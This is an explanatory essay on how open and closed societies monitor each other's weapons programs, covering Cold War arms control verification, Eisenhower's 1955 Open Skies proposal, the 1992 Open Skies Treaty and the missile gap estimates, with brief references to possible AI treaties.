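# Unequal Openness: How Open and Closed Societies Monitor Each Other's Technology Programs

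## Open and closed societies and the problem of verification

How easily a state can check whether another is keeping an arms control agreement depends partly on satellites and inspectors, and partly on how much the other state publishes about itself in the ordinary course of politics and business. During the Cold War the United States published a great deal about its weapons and the Soviet Union very little, and Americans argued for decades over whether this difference put their side at a disadvantage in any treaty. The argument has returned in discussions of possible agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI), with China now in the Soviet Union's place.

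An open society is a state whose press, legislature, courts, markets and scientists publish a lot of information relevant to government and company programs. A closed society controls publication, travel and association, so little about its programs becomes public without its consent. The philosophers Henri Bergson and Karl Popper popularized the term "open society". According to *The Open Society Revisited* (2025), Popper distinguished the two by how far each had built critical scrutiny of its politics into its institutions, which makes the difference one of degree.

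All governments keep secrets, but the economic historian Mark Harrison finds that open and closed societies differ in how far people could contest that secrecy. In Western democracies, according to his *Secrecy and the Soviet State* (University of Warwick, 2023), journalists, campaigners and politicians continually challenged the limits of official secrecy. The rules that set those limits were mostly public, so people could dispute them, sometimes in court.

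### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the party is keeping an agreement. Diplomats often treat the two as the same. In a CIA article about the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American–Soviet negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons, an intelligence officer remarked that people said "verification" where "monitoring" would have been more precise.

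Judging whether a country has violated a treaty takes several steps, which the physicist Allan Krass described in *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An agency gathers raw data, such as a satellite photograph or a seismograph trace, and processes it into usable form. Specialists then analyze the result and try to decide whether the event is a violation, but they can usually offer only a probability. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, forbade certain changes of more than 5 percent in a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry. Krass thought that the techniques of the time might establish a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence. More sensitive monitoring would catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. Politicians then weigh how much the possible violation matters and what to do about it.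 Krass observed that people at this stage may agree on what the evidence is but disagree about what it means.

Unilateral monitoring needs no cooperation from the observed state. It includes satellites, spies, intercepted signals and reading the other country's newspapers. Treaties call the remote-sensing part "national technical means," and several forbid the parties to interfere with it. Cooperative monitoring requires the observed state's permission. It includes on-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors, overflights of the kind President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955, and data exchange, in which each party declares its holdings as a starting point for checking. A panel of government experts made the same distinction in the United Nations (2007) report on verification, and added that cooperative arrangements most help states with few means of their own. States without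 strong intelligence services can also rely on another state's monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical treaty that includes the United States and China, in which a third country trusts the Americans to monitor China because they would have a strong incentive to do so.

Arms control writers have often described satellites as "non-intrusive" and inspectors as "intrusive". Krass distrusted these labels. He pointed out that, by the same usage, it would not be intrusive to photograph a house from the air, tap its telephone, question departing visitors and monitor the owner's bank account, as long as nobody stepped onto the property.

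All these methods also yield collateral information, which is anything the watcher learns beyond whether the other side is keeping the agreement. A photograph that confirms the number of missile silos also helps the watcher target them. Monitoring therefore has to show enough to prove compliance without showing so much that it endangers the monitored state. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

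### What an open society gives away

Baseline observability is the chance that unilateral monitoring alone would detect a violation. In an open society, the large amount of information that reaches the public raises this chance, although the channels that carry it were not designed for foreign intelligence services. The main channels are budgets, legislative hearings, trade and scientific journals, company filings, court cases and leaks. A closed state deals with each of these channels in its own way.

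An American president sends Congress budget documents that divide defense spending among hundreds of programs, while the Soviet Union published a single number. For 1983 it was $22.8 billion, and Time's *The Soviets* reported that Western intelligence experts believed the true amount to be ten times as large. A Hoover Institution essay recounts the historian R. W. Davies's finding that Stalin's Politburo decided to lie about military spending because the Soviet government had joined the League of Nations disarmament talks in 1930. By 1932 it was hiding two-thirds of defense outlays under civilian headings. It returned to publishing truthful figures in 1936, when hopes of disarmament had collapsed and it had nothing left to gain by lying.

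Even a truthful total for Soviet military spending might have been of little use. In October 1978, when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was promoting a limit on military budgets, CIA notes dismissed the idea as impossible to monitor. Moscow set its own prices, so it could buy more weapons under the same ceiling by lowering the nominal cost of each one. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* raises a related objection, that China's published figure, like the Soviet one, leaves out military research and development.

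Hearings and journals add details that budgets lack. Congressional committees question officials in public and publish the transcripts, while a closed state has no legislature that can insist on an answer. American trade journals discuss new hardware in articles and even advertisements. Soviet censors at Glavlit, the censorship office, worked alongside the KGB, the security police, and kept far more than military matters out of print. *The materiality of secrets*, a study of everyday secrecy in the postwar Soviet Union, lists economic statistics, news of accidents, map details and many scientific and technological advances among the censored subjects.

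A firm that sells shares to the public must tell investors about its finances and main risks, and a supplier's accounts can reveal a customer's plans. Soviet factories belonged to ministries and had no shareholders to inform. China is a mixed case because many of its technology companies sell shares and publish accounts. In Western countries, lawsuits also put contracts and testimony on the public record, and citizens have used freedom of information laws to challenge secrecy. In the Soviet Union, the security police drew up the lists of what was secret and supervised the secrecy offices inside institutes and factories, and no independent court could overrule them.

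Leaks threaten a closed state more than any other channel of information, so it makes leaking dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, provided they include asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Even where leaking is dangerous, a state that cheats still risks exposure. William Colby, who headed the CIA from 1973 to 1976, argued in June 1982 that Soviet leaders who planned to cheat would have to consider whether some official who knew of it would reveal it. The *Baltimore Sun* reported the remark in an article preserved with the CIA's *Response to USA Institute on Proposed Arms Control Topics* (1982).

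The gap in published information can also narrow without a change of policy in the closed state. By 2007 the United Nations panel could cite commercial satellite images, websites and the work of private organizations as public sources for verification. Censoring the domestic press does not stop foreign companies from photographing a country by satellite.

### Krass's two asymmetries

Arms control experts in the 1980s often said that verification was, in practice, a purely American concern. In *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his book, Krass called this half true. Soviet leaders mistrusted Washington as much as Washington mistrusted them, and on some points they pressed hard for limits they could check. Cruise missiles worried them because satellites cannot distinguish nuclear-armed missiles from conventional ones, and the American press would not have reported which kind a given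 aircraft was carrying on a given day. Still, verification was a much larger issue in American politics than in Soviet politics, which Krass attributed to two differences between the countries.

One difference between the two sides was how much they published about military matters. Open Soviet sources contained almost nothing. For the United States, Krass listed the defense secretary's annual report, the posture statement of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's budget, congressional debates, dozens of military and trade journals, and newspaper stories that drew on leaks. Much of this material was inaccurate, speculative or politically inspired, and there was more of it than any researcher could handle. Krass thought it still gave Soviet intelligence a much fuller picture of American forces and plans than American analysts could assemble from Soviet publications.

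The other was a difference in who had to be convinced. In Moscow, a few politically like-minded people near the top saw the intelligence and could decide among themselves whether to risk a treaty they could not fully verify. In Washington, a treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators could defeat it, and those who disliked it could take their case to the press. During SALT, the American negotiators constantly had Senator Henry Jackson's objections in mind. A president could try to avoid the two-thirds requirement by submitting an "agreement", which needs only simple majorities in both houses, and part of the first SALT accord of 1972 was approved that way. Jimmy Carter kept the option open for SALT II until late in the talks, then gave it up because he would have appeared to be evading the Senate.

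Krass judged this political asymmetry considerably more important than the one in published information. Secrecy made intelligence harder and more expensive to gather, but he saw that as mainly a technical problem and therefore manageable. The United States was going to spend the money anyway. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that tracking Soviet strategic forces was the country's highest intelligence priority with or without SALT. Krass also believed that the spending had produced results. He cited Colby, who had told a symposium in January 1983 that thirty years of work on modern intelligence had enabled the United States "to penetrate the screen of secrecy" around Soviet weapons and forces. But better satellites would not solve the political problem, because 67 senators would still have to agree on what the images meant.

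Colby had run the agency whose success he was describing, and he favored a freeze on nuclear weapons, so his word alone is weak evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had reviewed the classified record on SALT II, was more cautious in its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979). It concluded that the United States could monitor most of the treaty's numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Limits on the quality of weapons were far harder to monitor, and a few provisions could be monitored only with low confidence. The committee also noted that earlier American estimates of Soviet deployments had been both too high and too low. Dewey (1987) wrote in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation report, that a large Soviet radar in Siberia went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look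 there.

Krass's ranking is therefore most convincing for large objects that satellites can count, such as missile silos. When a banned item is small or resembles a permitted one, the shortage of published information may be the greater handicap.

### Three complaints

Critics of agreements between open and closed states have made three complaints, often together. These need to be tested separately because fixing one problem can make another worse. For instance, more inspection would make a closed state's cheating easier to catch, but it would also let that state's inspectors into more American factories.

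The most familiar complaint is that a democracy's violations are caught more often. Dewey argued that the open and adversarial American system forces Washington to comply, and that Moscow could learn much of what it needed from the news media and congressional hearings, while the United States had no such assurance about a secretive rival with a record of violations. The State Department had made a similar argument against a nuclear freeze in April 1982, saying that the United States would observe it fully but that considerable doubt would remain about the Soviets. Colby accepted that the Soviets might make something in a salt mine without anyone noticing, but doubted that they could do so on a strategically important scale before someone found out. As his reply suggests, the complaint compares the two countries' chances of detection but ignores how high each one is. If a violation had a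 95 percent chance of discovery in one country and an 80 percent chance in the other, the treaty would be lopsided but might still deter both.

Another complaint is that the closed rival gains more collateral information that it can put to military or commercial use. When a senator suggested that Americans would not want communists running around their defense plants, Colby answered that he was "not sure that Lockheed would particularly like to see Soviet colonels" in its secret aircraft workshop. Private companies also have trade secrets to protect, and the United Nations panel counted commercial confidentiality among the factors that affect what inspection a state will accept. Soviet officials, in turn, complained for decades that inspection was disguised espionage. A country that publishes little has more left for an inspector to discover, so it is not obvious which side would lose more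 from the same visit.

The last complaint is that a democracy is harder to satisfy with evidence. Krass had asked whether the Soviet Union was demonstrating its compliance for the benefit of the president or the Senate. The public also had doubts. Dewey cited one poll in which 65 percent of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word, and a 1986 Gallup poll in which 81 percent believed that it had not lived up to SALT II. Some of the doubts officials voiced were a cover for other objections. The Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but Krass quoted an analysis which found that many of the officials involved opposed any such ban, verifiable or not. Better evidence could have eased concerns about verification without winning over people who did not want the treaty.

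## The Open Skies proposal of 1955

In 1955 the Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to fear what mutual inspection would reveal. On July 21, at a Geneva summit with the Soviet, British and French leaders, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their territory to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which became known as Open Skies. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) uses it as a case of failed nuclear cooperation between great powers.

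Eisenhower's *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed two practical steps. Each country would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", and each would let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The plan included no arms reductions, but Eisenhower presented it as a first step toward broader inspection and disarmament. He admitted that no known inspection method could confirm that nuclear weapons had been eliminated.

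The stated aim of the Open Skies proposal was to prevent surprise attack. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the reasoning a week later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He argued that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping destruction in return, and that no state could be certain of this if overflights made surprise impossible.

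At the end of August, American diplomats gave a United Nations disarmament subcommittee a more detailed version, which the arms control researcher Jane Boulden describes in *Open Skies* (1990). The "blueprints" would list the strength, command structure and location of all major military units, along with every military plant and installation. The two countries would exchange similar types of information simultaneously, so that neither could receive the other's and then delay sending its own. Observers on the ground would check the lists. Each side could fly as many missions as it liked in its own aircraft, with a representative of the host country on board. The exchange would not include nuclear weapon designs, which the United States guarded closely.

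### From Quantico to Geneva

The idea came from a panel of experts whom Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, had assembled at the Quantico marine base in Virginia to prepare for the summit. Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had heard of mutual aerial inspection at an arms control meeting and suggested it to the others. According to Boulden, the panel believed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. It therefore wanted a proposal to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow failed the test, the United States could begin a large spending program to stay ahead.

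In *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, Charles Taquey (1955) observed that the panel's papers only listed tactical moves to extract concessions from the enemy without weakening American deterrence, and were not presented as a strategy for the summit.

Dulles resisted at first, partly because the advice had bypassed him. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) shows him telling Rockefeller on July 12 that he questioned whether the president should receive such advice from outside the department. By the evening of July 20 he had changed his mind. Boulden attributes the change to the proposal's drama and its lack of risk for the United States.

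The Americans took care to make the offer look unplanned. Dulles (1955), in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, instructed officials in Washington not to hint that the president had prepared it in advance. He hoped its "spectacular appearance" would take away the propaganda advantage Moscow had gained from its slogan "ban the bomb".

### What each side already knew

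In the same telegram, Dulles wrote that American military advisers agreed the United States would obtain more information than the Soviets would. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic.

Eisenhower had explained why that morning at breakfast with the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955), he said that the United States would lose nothing from mutual overflights, because there was no Iron Curtain on the American side and the Russians already knew where its installations were. He gave the example of the Smyth report, the government's official 1945 history of the atomic bomb project. He recalled that it contained a complete map of Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, which he called "a perfect bomber's map". When Dulles worried about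 the Soviets watching war games from the air, Eisenhower replied that he would just as soon let them watch.

*Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, a 1956 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called the plan "not an equal bargain". It argued that anyone could photograph 99 percent of American territory by hiring a private airplane, and that the Russians had surely done so. American pictures of the Soviet Union were patchy because Soviet defenses shot down aircraft that flew far past the border, and balloons with cameras drifted with the wind.

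These were American guesses about Soviet knowledge, and the people making them had reason to persuade themselves that the offer would give away little. A map from 1945 could not show how many bombers stood on a runway on a particular morning, so regular flights would have given Moscow information that American publications did not. But the officials who approved the plan widely believed that the United States would gain more, and none of the records from that week shows anyone disputing it.

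### The Soviet response

Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin, who was chairing the session, made friendly first remarks. At the buffet afterward, Communist Party leader Nikita Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. Charles Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet*, described the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He argued that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, and that the American plan left them as they were or even allowed them to grow.

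Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, that during the war he would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but pointed out that this had been in wartime. Eisenhower answered that the same knowledge in peacetime would reassure both countries. In Bohlen's account, Khrushchev spoke of intelligence-gathering "on both sides" and did not object that the Americans would learn more. That objection would have meant admitting how much the Soviet Union relied on concealment.

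Bulganin answered publicly two weeks later, before the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. He said aerial photography would not work because both countries were so large that one could hide anything in them. He also objected that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries, where the United States had many bases. The air force magazine noted that these arguments fit together poorly, since extending photography to more countries makes little sense if photography is useless. In a letter to Eisenhower on September 19, which Boulden quotes, Bulganin accepted an exchange of military information in principle but wanted all states to submit it to an international control organization.

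The United States tried to meet the objection about bases. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1956) said that inspection could cover American and Soviet forces abroad if the other countries concerned agreed. Moscow's main condition was harder to satisfy. In the fall of 1955, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told his Western counterparts that aerial photography might be acceptable, but only in the final stage of an agreement to reduce armaments and abolish atomic weapons. Both governments had already admitted that nobody could enforce a ban on atomic weapons, so this stage was unlikely ever to come. That December, the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with the Soviet bloc opposed, for a resolution that gave Open Skies special emphasis.

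### The plan that Open Skies displaced

On May 10, 1955, ten weeks before Geneva, the Soviet Union made its own proposal against surprise attack. It suggested that an international body station inspectors at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields, where they would see an army mobilizing. Moscow had previously insisted that substantial disarmament come before any serious inspection. In his SIPRI book, Krass treats the proposal as a major concession because it offered control posts during the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said at the time that the Soviet Union had "reversed its line".

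The talks then stopped at American request, although the Soviet delegation wanted to continue. The United States later withdrew all its pre-Geneva positions on disarmament levels and concentrated on Open Skies. In Krass's view, this undid the spring's progress and returned the argument over inspection and disarmament to its starting point.

In 1952 the United States had proposed limiting American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 million and 1.5 million men each. According to the air force magazine, it believed the Communist governments would never agree. In May 1955 Moscow accepted the figure of 1.5 million. The United States no longer wanted the deal and retreated, because it would have had to give up its overseas bases or leave them almost empty.

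Eisenhower was willing to add the Soviet control posts to his own inspection plan. He told the National Security Council on July 28 that he had offered Khrushchev a trade at the buffet, in which each side would accept the other's plan, and that Khrushchev had walked off without replying. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1955) repeated in October that the United States could accept inspection teams at key points. But he doubted that the posts would be practical, because they needed so many inspectors. They also suited an older kind of war. Inspectors at a railway junction could watch an army mobilize, but bombers might strike before it mobilized. Although the United States would accept the posts, Open Skies displaced the larger bargain they belonged to, in which inspection and cuts in forces would have gone forward together.

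### Show, reassurance or target data

Historians disagree about what the Americans wanted from the plan. Marc Trachtenberg, in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, considers it one-sided and largely for show. He argues that American planners thought they might have to strike first with nuclear weapons in a war, which required a superiority large enough to prevent serious retaliation. In his view, Moscow would never sign an agreement that fixed it in an inferior position, so real nuclear arms control was out of reach, and arms control became an exercise in public relations, especially for Dulles. He quotes Eisenhower's remark that overflights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians", and says that the Americans assumed Moscow would probably refuse.

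He also doubts that the plan would have achieved its stated purpose. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said he could mount a surprise attack on Russia however many overflights took place. A later official paper in the State Department's published records said Open Skies might give timely warning of an attack by conventional ground or sea forces, but that was not the attack Washington feared most.

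Krass finds two motives for the offer. Declassified documents convinced him that top American officials feared a Soviet surprise attack, so the offer expressed a real wish to reduce suspicion. The same documents showed that in 1955 the United States already had the weapons for a nuclear attack on Soviet nuclear forces but did not know where all the targets were, and its target lists relied partly on guesswork. Open Skies photographs would have fixed this weakness, the most serious in American war plans, and Krass thinks this was the main reason the Soviet Union refused.

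Charles Appleby's 1987 dissertation on Eisenhower and arms control takes the president's efforts much more seriously. Trachtenberg disagrees with it but calls it the best study of the subject. In *Eisenhower's disarmament dilemma*, David Tal argues that Eisenhower did not expect nuclear weapons to cause a war and even thought them the best guarantee against one. In Tal's account, Eisenhower believed the danger came from a repressive and closed Soviet regime. If Tal is right, opening up the Soviet Union was an end in itself for Eisenhower, and the lack of disarmament in the plan is no evidence that he was insincere.

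The private records support different readings of different officials' intentions. On July 28 Dulles told the National Security Council that the plan was serious and that the government should not follow it up like a propaganda stunt. On October 13 he told another meeting (National Security Council, 1955) that its primary purpose had been to change the atmosphere of the world. He also said it had put the Russians "on the hook", and he did not want to let them off. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had suggested winning Soviet agreement with a smaller trial, in a strip of territory perhaps one or two hundred miles wide. Dulles therefore doubted that the trial was wise, since he feared that Moscow would accept the strip and use it to avoid the rest of the plan.

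Eisenhower's behavior suggests that he would have gone through with the plan. When Khrushchev remarked at Geneva that some people made proposals knowing they would be rejected, Eisenhower replied, "Take me up on my proposal." In private he urged his advisers to keep pressing the plan, even if that meant accepting some Soviet ideas. The offer heavily favored the United States and a refusal was expected, but neither fact shows that he was bluffing. The United States would gain intelligence and some protection against surprise attack if Moscow accepted, and would gain in world opinion if Moscow refused.

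### Equal access and unequal gains

A hypothetical example shows the arithmetic behind the American expectation. If Moscow already knew about 90 percent of American installations, Washington knew about 30 percent of Soviet ones, and overflights revealed 80 percent of the installations each side did not yet know about, Moscow would discover 8 percent of American installations and Washington would discover 56 percent of Soviet ones, seven times as large a share. Moscow would still know more overall, with 98 percent to Washington's 86 percent.

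If *a* is the share of American sites that Moscow knows, *s* the share of Soviet sites that Washington knows, and *p* the share of unknown sites that the flights reveal, then Moscow gains *p*(1 − *a*) and Washington gains *p*(1 − *s*). The gap in knowledge shrinks from *a* − *s* to (1 − *p*)(*a* − *s*). The side that knew less gains more, but it never overtakes the other as long as the flights work equally well over both countries. Bulganin claimed that hiding things from the air was easy, and if one country can hide more than the other, the remaining gap also depends on that difference.

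Whether the proposal was fair depends on the starting point. The United States was asking for much more than it gave, relative to the situation in July 1955. But if the plan is judged by what each side would know at the end, it reduced an advantage that Moscow had held for years without giving anything in return. The Soviet Union could answer that it had never asked the United States to publish the Smyth report. Americans published such things for their own reasons, and reading a rival's publications does not ordinarily oblige a country to offer something in exchange.

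A stronger Soviet argument is that secrecy partly offset American superiority in weapons. The United States had far more nuclear weapons and bombers in 1955, but Soviet secrecy made the bombers' targets hard to find. Open Skies would have narrowed the gap in knowledge without changing the gap in forces. Krass concludes that such an arrangement can endanger the weaker party when the two sides remain hostile. By itself, the proposal would probably have left the Soviet Union even less secure relative to the United States.

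Moscow's insistence on linking inspection to disarmament makes sense in this light. Access to its territory was valuable, and it wanted concessions in return. According to the air force magazine, it wanted the ceiling of 1.5 million men, which would also lead to a reduction in American overseas bases. The magazine blamed Washington for encouraging Moscow to demand more by making it obvious how badly the United States wanted the flights. In 1956 the United States offered a ceiling of 2.5 million, which would have cut its own forces by about 14 percent, and Moscow was furious that the lower figure had been dropped.

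The Americans also lost support among their allies. Britain and France had spent years narrowing the differences over arms reductions and had voters who wanted results, so they could not endorse inspection without disarmament. That summer the American ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, dropped the demand that aerial inspection come first and hinted that a trial over a small part of each country would be enough. By then the Soviet position had hardened, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, was calling the flights "notorious".

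*From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* (Tal, 2008) traces how the idea became a scheme for limited inspection zones in Central Europe and the Arctic, which West Germany and France blocked. Meanwhile, the United States began photographing the Soviet Union without permission, using U-2 aircraft from 1956 and satellites from 1960.

### The 1992 Open Skies Treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, when the Soviet Union was becoming more willing to accept inspection. Ministers from 24 countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on March 24, 1992, and it entered into force in 2002. It covered territory from Vancouver east to Vladivostok. It was meant to build confidence by letting countries observe one another's military forces, without limiting those forces.

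The treaty placed far more restrictions on the observer than Eisenhower's plan had. The United States had to accept 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus together also had to accept 42, and smaller countries had to accept fewer. *Open Skies*, a 1996 guide from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the permitted equipment as cameras, infrared scanners and radar that could work at night and through clouds. The treaty also limited image resolution, to 30 centimeters for photographs. This was sharp enough to recognize vehicles and industrial equipment, and sharper than commercial satellites could manage in the 1990s.

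Any party could obtain the images from any flight. This mattered most to countries without reconnaissance satellites, because they could then see what their neighbors were doing without relying on Washington. The observed country received 72 hours' notice of a mission, which gave it some protection. The FAS guide describes an American system that warned military and industrial sites so they could cover sensitive equipment or move it indoors. Three days was enough time for a company to hide a prototype, but not for an army to hide its tank divisions.

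Some American officers still disliked the exposure. A 2016 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, called it surprising that they were criticizing the treaty for requiring too much transparency, since transparency was its whole purpose. Their position resembled Khrushchev's in 1955 more than Eisenhower's. The United States now had the better unilateral monitoring, as the Soviet Union had in 1955. Its satellites were excellent and it learned relatively little from flying over Russia, so Moscow probably gained more from equal access.

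Disputes over restricted flights damaged the treaty more visibly. Russia limited missions over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. It also refused flights near the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognized as independent. Washington called these restrictions violations and imposed its own limits on Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska. The first Trump administration withdrew the United States in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share their images of its territory with Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. The treaty still had 32 parties, most of them European, but no longer covered either of the countries in Eisenhower's original proposal.

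## The missile gap and the price of Soviet secrecy

After Khrushchev refused overflights in 1955, American intelligence had to estimate Soviet missile strength from very little evidence. Between 1957 and 1961 it greatly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would deploy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Americans called the Soviet lead they feared the "missile gap". By the fall of 1961 Washington had learned that the United States was ahead.

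### Estimating a hidden force

In March 1957, the CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), a review of earlier forecasts, described firm evidence on Soviet missiles as still "extremely meager". The Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American analysts had expected the first ten or so Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, but the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In December the CIA (1957) judged that Moscow could have 100 ICBMs about a year after that date, and 500 within two or at most three years.

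These figures described Soviet industry's capacity, but analysts knew far less about what it was actually doing. They could follow test flights but acknowledged in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the missile program that the tests did not show exactly when trained units would have missiles ready to fire.

The main forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA, the armed services and other agencies gave a joint view and recorded their dissents. For the February 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), analysts worked backward from what Soviet planners might want. They calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. They saw no sign of a crash program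 on that scale, so they settled on an estimate of 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The analysts had to guess at secret Soviet plans, but they assumed that Soviet planners could predict American programs fairly accurately from open sources.

By August 1960, American intelligence analysts still could not positively identify a single operational Soviet launch site away from the test ranges. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* acknowledged that there was too little direct evidence and that it relied partly on Soviet strategic ideas and production habits. The head of the CIA expected about 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Army and Navy 200, and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that his colleagues were overestimating Soviet strength by dismissing this evidence as insufficient. The Air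 Force, which operated the American bombers and land-based ICBMs, had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, and its forecasts for 1963 were the highest in both estimates. The lack of evidence made it easier for institutional interests to influence the forecasts.

### U-2 flights and Corona satellites

The CIA had few well-placed agents inside the Soviet Union. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird (2013) credits the breakthrough to American cameras on the high-flying U-2 aircraft and the Corona satellites. The U-2s had photographed only strips of Soviet territory when air defenses shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights. Corona returned its first film that August and could cover much more ground without risking a pilot.

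A failure to find missiles means little if the cameras have seen only a small part of the country. If they have covered a share *c* of the likely areas, and *n* launch complexes are scattered at random, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *c*)^*n*. The February 1960 estimate predicted 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year, enough to fill four or five complexes at eight launchers each, the size analysts later assumed. If the U-2s had covered a quarter of the likely areas, they would have had a 24 to 32 percent chance of missing every complex. The Army was right to count photographs showing no missiles as evidence, though in 1960 that evidence may not have been strong.

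The agencies lowered their estimates in stages. By May 1961, the CIA had reduced its figure for mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). It conceded that a strict reading of the evidence could put the number below 50. The joint estimate in June also gave 50 to 100. A later memorandum in the State Department's records called this range probably too high and reported that opinions within the intelligence agencies ran from "a few" to 125.

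On September 21 the agencies reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They explained in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had also learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges, so they knew what to look for. A force of 150 launchers would have filled about 19 complexes, and coverage of half the likely areas should have revealed nine or ten. The analysts had found only five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected. John Gresham, a writer on military history, adds that some of the intelligence came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer whom Moscow later executed for spying.

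| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Other views at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | All agencies within this range |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 (Army and Navy), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | From "a few" to 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 (Air Force) |
| Actually deployed in 1961 | About 4 | |

The last figure, which historians commonly give, refers to launchers for the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Even the September estimate was too high, although it allowed that the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo. The earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe but not America was much more accurate, and the photographs supported it.

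### How secrecy led to a larger American force

Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimates. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, traces their missile claims from November 1958, when Khrushchev began saying that ICBMs were in production. By January 1960 he was saying that the Soviet Union had enough rockets to wipe any attacker "from the face of the earth". His defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, added that launch sites were far easier to hide than airfields. An earlier example was the Aviation Day display of 1955, when 29 heavy bombers flew past Western visitors, although later estimates suggested that the Soviet Union had only ten in operation.

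Americans had no detailed Soviet budgets or hearings to check the Soviet boasts against, so they had to rely on the boasts themselves, the test flights and their own calculations. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* traces the perceived gap to their comparison of the missiles the United States planned to build with those the Soviet Union might build.

Military planners also had reason to prepare for more missiles than their best guess. If they guessed too low, a surprise attack might destroy the American bombers on the ground, while guessing too high would only waste money. Suppose a planner considers underestimating by one missile nine times as bad as overestimating by one. The planner should then prepare for a number that the rival has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. If the best guess is 100 missiles and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, that number is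 about 126. With the same best guess and a standard deviation of 80, it is about 203. By making estimates less certain, secrecy can therefore lead a rival to build more arms even when its estimates are right on average. In this case, the American estimates were also too high.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961 he asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and Minuteman ICBMs, six months before the estimate of Soviet ICBMs fell to 10–25. Gresham writes that Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, wanted to match the American missile force to the Soviet one and had to depend on these uncertain estimates. The Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built.

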